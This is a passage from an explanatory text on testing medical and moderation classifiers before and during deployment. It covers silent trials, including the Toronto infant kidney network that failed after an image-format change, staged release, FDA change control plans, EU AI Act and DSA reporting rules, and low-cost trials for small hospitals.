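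The hospital could instead restrict the classifier to conditions it has already tested. Lohn acknowledges that this lowers the risk, and gives the example of keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry places. A hospital could use a classifier only for adults scanned on the machines in its test sample, and send everyone else to a doctor. If this reduced the untested share of positives from 5% to 0.5%, the overall limit on the miss rate would fall from 5.95% to about 1.5%.

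The restriction works only for criteria that the software can check. It can read a patient's age and the scanner model from the record, but it may not detect an undiagnosed heart condition that looks like pneumonia. The hospital also has to repeat the test as its patients and treatments change. If both requirements are met, a restricted range makes a binomial limit of 1% or 2% realistic for a large hospital, though Lohn's higher safety levels remain unattainable for rare diseases.

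Restricting the inputs a classifier handles is much less useful for moderation and email. A platform can restrict a classifier to one language, but an upper bound on its error calculated from last month's messages may no longer hold once senders change their wording.

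## Silent trials and the evidence regulators require

A hospital that calculates a classifier's error rate, or an upper limit on it, from old records assumes that the classifier will receive the same information in live use. This may be wrong if, for example, the archive lists a blood result under the time the nurse drew the blood, but the laboratory reported it two hours later. In a silent trial, the hospital checks for such differences by running the classifier on current patients while hiding its output from the people who treat them.

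### How a silent trial works

Before the trial, the hospital writes down what the classifier is for, which version it will test and at what threshold. The purpose has to be specific enough for the team to know which patients to include and when the score must be ready, such as "flagging chest X-rays of adult emergency patients so that a radiologist reads them within an hour" rather than "detecting pneumonia". A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the results tends to pick one that did well by luck, as in the study of intensive-care alarms.

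In a silent trial, the software scores each patient when staff would need the score, but stores it where they can't see it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial of this kind at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The researchers calculated its accuracy each month, which can reveal a decline that a single six-month figure would hide.

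Next, the hospital collects the correct labels. The doctors who assign them should not see the scores, because a high score might influence a borderline diagnosis. To save work, they can check every flagged patient and a random sample of the others. Suppose a classifier flags 1,700 of 10,000 patients, and doctors confirm pneumonia in 800 of them. They also check 1,000 of the 8,300 unflagged patients and find 24 cases. This implies about 199 missed cases among the 8,300, so sensitivity is about 80%. Sampling saves 7,300 reviews but makes the estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 86%.

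The hospital then compares errors between sites, scanners and patient groups, using the threshold it fixed beforehand. It should also choose the groups beforehand, because if it tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of looking unusually bad by luck, at least one will do so about 64% of the time.

The plan also needs rules for ending the trial. A hospital might decide to deploy the classifier only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is above 75% and nurses would get no more than two alerts per shift. It might also decide to stop the trial early if the classifier misses more than a set number of cases. Without such rules, a team may keep checking until the results look good. Five checks of accumulating data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly approving the classifier, raise the overall chance to about 14%. The plan should also state when researchers must alert doctors during the trial,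 for example if they notice that doctors have overlooked a patient in immediate danger.

### A kidney classifier that flagged every infant

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. In many infants it goes away by itself, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a neural network designed to use ultrasound images to distinguish the two groups. They hoped it would spare infants invasive tests, which can involve radiation, a needle in a vein and a urinary catheter.

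The researchers, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, had 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients and held back a random fifth for testing. They set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. From August to December 2020, they ran the network silently on 523 new examinations from 150 patients, 136 of which showed an obstructed kidney. The table gives the results for the image-only version.

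| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examinations from the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original network | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, corrected image format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained network | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the network flagged every kidney, including all 387 without an obstruction. The confidence interval for its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests it gave nearly every kidney the same score.

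The main cause of the network's poor performance was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. When Kwong and colleagues saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the network, the AUROC rose to 0.84. They had first suspected a change in the patients. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the network each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

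They did not release this corrected version. They retrained the network on the original and new examinations together, then ran a second silent trial on 711 further examinations from 202 patients. They needed this second trial because they had used the first one to find the fault, so it could no longer serve as an independent test.

The retrained network ranked kidneys as well as the original had on its own data, but its threshold still did not transfer. It flagged nearly half of the kidneys without an obstruction, so only about one flag in five was correct. The researchers may have accepted this because they had judged misses to be much more harmful than false alarms. But a higher threshold could probably have reduced the false alarms and still met the 90% target.

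Kwong and colleagues also checked whether a version of the network that used age and side performed differently by sex, side, ultrasound machine or postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group where they could calculate it. They say specificity was above 50% in every group, although their table gives 48% for patients with swelling on the left side. Some groups were tiny, and the reported sensitivity of 100% for girls is based on only six examinations of obstructed kidneys. Only 28 patients in the whole second trial had an obstruction. Even if the network had missed none of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would have been about 10%.

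### Results from other silent trials

Other published silent trials report smaller drops in performance. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, reports a silent test of 12 models that predict laboratory results. The AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on past records, possibly because some data that looked available in the archive were not available when the model needed them. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* also reports a decline when a system that looks for side effects of cancer treatment ran silently on 884 clinical notes over three months in 2025.

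A silent trial can also show that the disease is rarer or more common than in the old data. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that 10.1% of 375 X-ray examinations in a silent run in May and June 2020 came before a deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the retrospective test. If a classifier had a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both periods, its PPV would fall from 50% to 31%.

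Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and included 75. Most reported AUROC, PPV and similar measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was clinically true for the patients in the trial. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, but an international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Its leader, Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the Toronto study, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool.

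### What silence cannot show

A silent trial measures the classifier's errors, but patients benefit only if staff respond well to its output. Staff don't see that output during the trial, so researchers cannot measure alert fatigue or automation bias. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge a classifier as they would a treatment, by its effect on patient outcomes, and treats silent trials as a step before experiments that measure this effect.

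Once staff see the alerts, their treatment also changes the data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A classifier flags 100 patients, including 40 of these 50, so in a silent trial its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 40%. After the hospital turns on the alerts, early treatment prevents half of the 40 deteriorations. The records now show 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 10 among the others. Sensitivity appears to have fallen to 67% and PPV to 20%, although the classifier is unchanged and 20 patients are better off. If the developer retrained it on these records without accounting for treatment, it would underestimate the risk of patients like those 20. Alerts can also raise these figures. A sepsis alert, for example, may prompt the orders that define a case.

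A silent trial of a new spam filter cannot show how spammers will respond, because they have no reason to rewrite their messages until the filter blocks them.

### Staged release

Staged release addresses these gaps by letting the classifier affect a few people before it affects everyone. A hospital could turn on the alerts in one ward, measure how often staff act on them and how patients fare, and extend them to the next ward only if the results meet targets it set in advance. If it chooses the order of the wards at random, the wards still waiting provide a fair comparison. The comparison may still miss rare harms, because few serious outcomes occur in one ward over a few months.

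*Accelerating health system innovation* describes such a sequence at Duke University's health system. Developers first test a model on past patients, including recent patients and community hospital patients where possible, and then run it silently. They measure the workload, such as alerts per shift, and the consequences of false positives and false negatives. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a chest X-ray system in the UK's National Health Service. Radiologists did not see the system's output at first, and the team used the results to configure it and prepare the safety documents for its use.

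Platforms and mail providers can go through the same stages faster because they receive so many messages. A platform could run a new classifier in the background and have moderators label a random sample of comments. It could then let the classifier flag comments for moderators to review, and only later let it remove comments by itself. A mail provider could apply a new filter to 1% of accounts and move suspected spam to a folder instead of deleting it, so recipients can still find legitimate messages that were misclassified.

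### US rules for medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many medical classifiers. Retraining can help a classifier adapt to new patients, but a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve planned changes in advance. The plan should include a description of modifications, a modification protocol that explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and an impact assessment that covers their benefits and risks.

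For example, the maker of an X-ray classifier might plan to retrain it for a new scanner. The protocol could require 500 labelled images from that scanner and a sensitivity of at least 90% before hospitals receive the update. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan can cover updates for all users or for particular sites, and that some changes will still need a new submission.

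A change control plan applies when the manufacturer changes the device. If a hospital's patients change but the device stays the same, the plan does not by itself require anyone to measure the device's error again. In September 2025 the FDA separately asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use and detect changes in it, but this request does not require manufacturers or hospitals to act.

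### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers' instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Medical classifiers are generally high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity and does not require a test at each hospital. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness rules.

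These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national systems for assessing compliance were late, which made the Act harder to comply with than expected. EU medical device law still applies.

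The amendment also leaves open how much of Article 15 will apply to medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

The new duties may not apply to older classifiers. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using a 2027 classifier on a very different group of patients without bringing it under the Act, because the classifier's design would not have changed.

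### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires providers of online intermediary services to publish reports on their content moderation rather than seek approval for it. According to the European Commission, they have had to report at least once a year since February 2024. Article 15, as quoted in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. The paper warns that platforms may choose their own test data and measures, which would make the reports inconsistent.

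Common templates for platforms' transparency reports have applied since July 2025 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025). The first reports in the new format were due in February 2026, and the largest platforms must publish twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). A common format makes the figures easier to find and compare, but two platforms can still measure accuracy on different kinds of posts.

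From July to December 2025, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and TikTok confirmed 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions as correct, according to Social Media Today's account of the company's public report. The second figure is close to a PPV because it covers only the posts on which the system acted, so it does not measure how much abuse the system missed. If 50,000 posts broke the rules and a classifier removed 10,000 posts, 97.6% of them correctly, it would have caught only 9,760 violations, or about 20%.

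The figure also depends on how TikTok confirms a decision. If a decision counts as correct unless a user successfully appeals, unchallenged mistakes will make the system look more accurate than it is. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 cases, overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The 52% is not an error rate for moderation in general either, because people mostly dispute decisions they believe are wrong.

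TikTok's accuracy figures are hard to compare over time because the company described them differently and the templates changed between reports. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for its moderation systems. A fall to 97.6% would mean that the share of errors had tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, but some or all of the fall may come from a new way of counting. A six-month average can also combine results from several versions of a classifier.

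The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. The breakdown could show that a classifier flags too many German posts, for example, but not that it misjudges African American English, which would count as English, or Hindi, which is not an official EU language.

### Mail filters

The law requires much less of spam filters. EU officials treat them as a standard example of minimal-risk AI, so the AI Act's accuracy duties for high-risk systems do not apply. It is less clear whether the DSA requires email providers to report the error rates of their spam filters. Under its recitals, email is not an online platform, but web-based email may be an intermediary service. Article 15 applies to intermediary services that moderate content, and it is unclear from the text whether spam filtering counts as content moderation. In the United States, Section 230 of the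 Communications Decency Act protects providers that in good faith block material they consider objectionable, and does not require them to measure how much legitimate mail they block.

The senders and recipients of lost mail therefore have less public information than patients or social media users, even though they are the least likely to notice an error. A provider can run silent trials voluntarily, but outsiders learn nothing from the results unless the provider publishes them.

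### Reporting is not proof of safety

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for medical studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Under the checklist, researchers should describe where and when they collected the data, which patients they included, and how they defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing data. They should also describe differences between the development and evaluation data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients.

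This information would help a hospital judge whether a study's patients resemble its own. It would also have exposed the different definitions of sepsis behind the conflicting results for Epic's model. But a study can follow every item on the checklist and still report a dangerous classifier. The first Toronto trial could have done so with a specificity of 0%. Similarly, a platform complies with the DSA's reporting rule by publishing its error rate, however high the rate is.

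### How often classifiers get independent or local tests

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercially available AI devices that analyse eye images. Seven of them (19%) had no published peer-reviewed evidence, and another eight (22%) had only one validation study. Of the 131 studies the review found, 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and only 8% compared two or more devices directly. Manufacturers may have given regulators unpublished results, so these figures cover only the evidence that a hospital can check for itself.

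Hospitals also often use models without local tests. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that belonged to a larger health system were more likely to run these checks. The survey did not measure how good the checks were, so a hospital that looked at a few dozen records may count the same as one that ran a six-month silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models.

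### What a small hospital can afford

A full silent trial takes a lot of staff time. In the pneumonia example, doctors reviewed 2,700 patients, which takes 225 hours at five minutes each. The hospital also needs someone to connect the classifier to its records. Small hospitals also have too few cases. A hospital that takes 3,000 chest X-rays a year, with a pneumonia prevalence of 2%, would need five years to collect the 300 cases required to show a miss rate below 1%.

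A much smaller trial can still detect serious faults. Ten patients without an obstruction would have been enough to reveal one in the Toronto network. If the network had kept its original specificity of 69%, it would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of flagging ten out of ten unobstructed kidneys, assuming independent results.

A year-long silent trial would also detect a moderate loss of sensitivity. Suppose the small hospital expects the classifier to detect 80% of cases, but it detects only 60%. With 60 cases a year, the hospital would expect 12 misses but find about 24, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. If the hospital had relied on the classifier from the start, about 12 more patients a year than expected could have gone home undiagnosed, unless doctors found the disease by other means.

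Several small hospitals can share the cost by running one trial together, especially if they use the same scanners and record system. Each should still check the results for a few dozen of its own patients, because the group's average could hide a fault in one hospital's image files.
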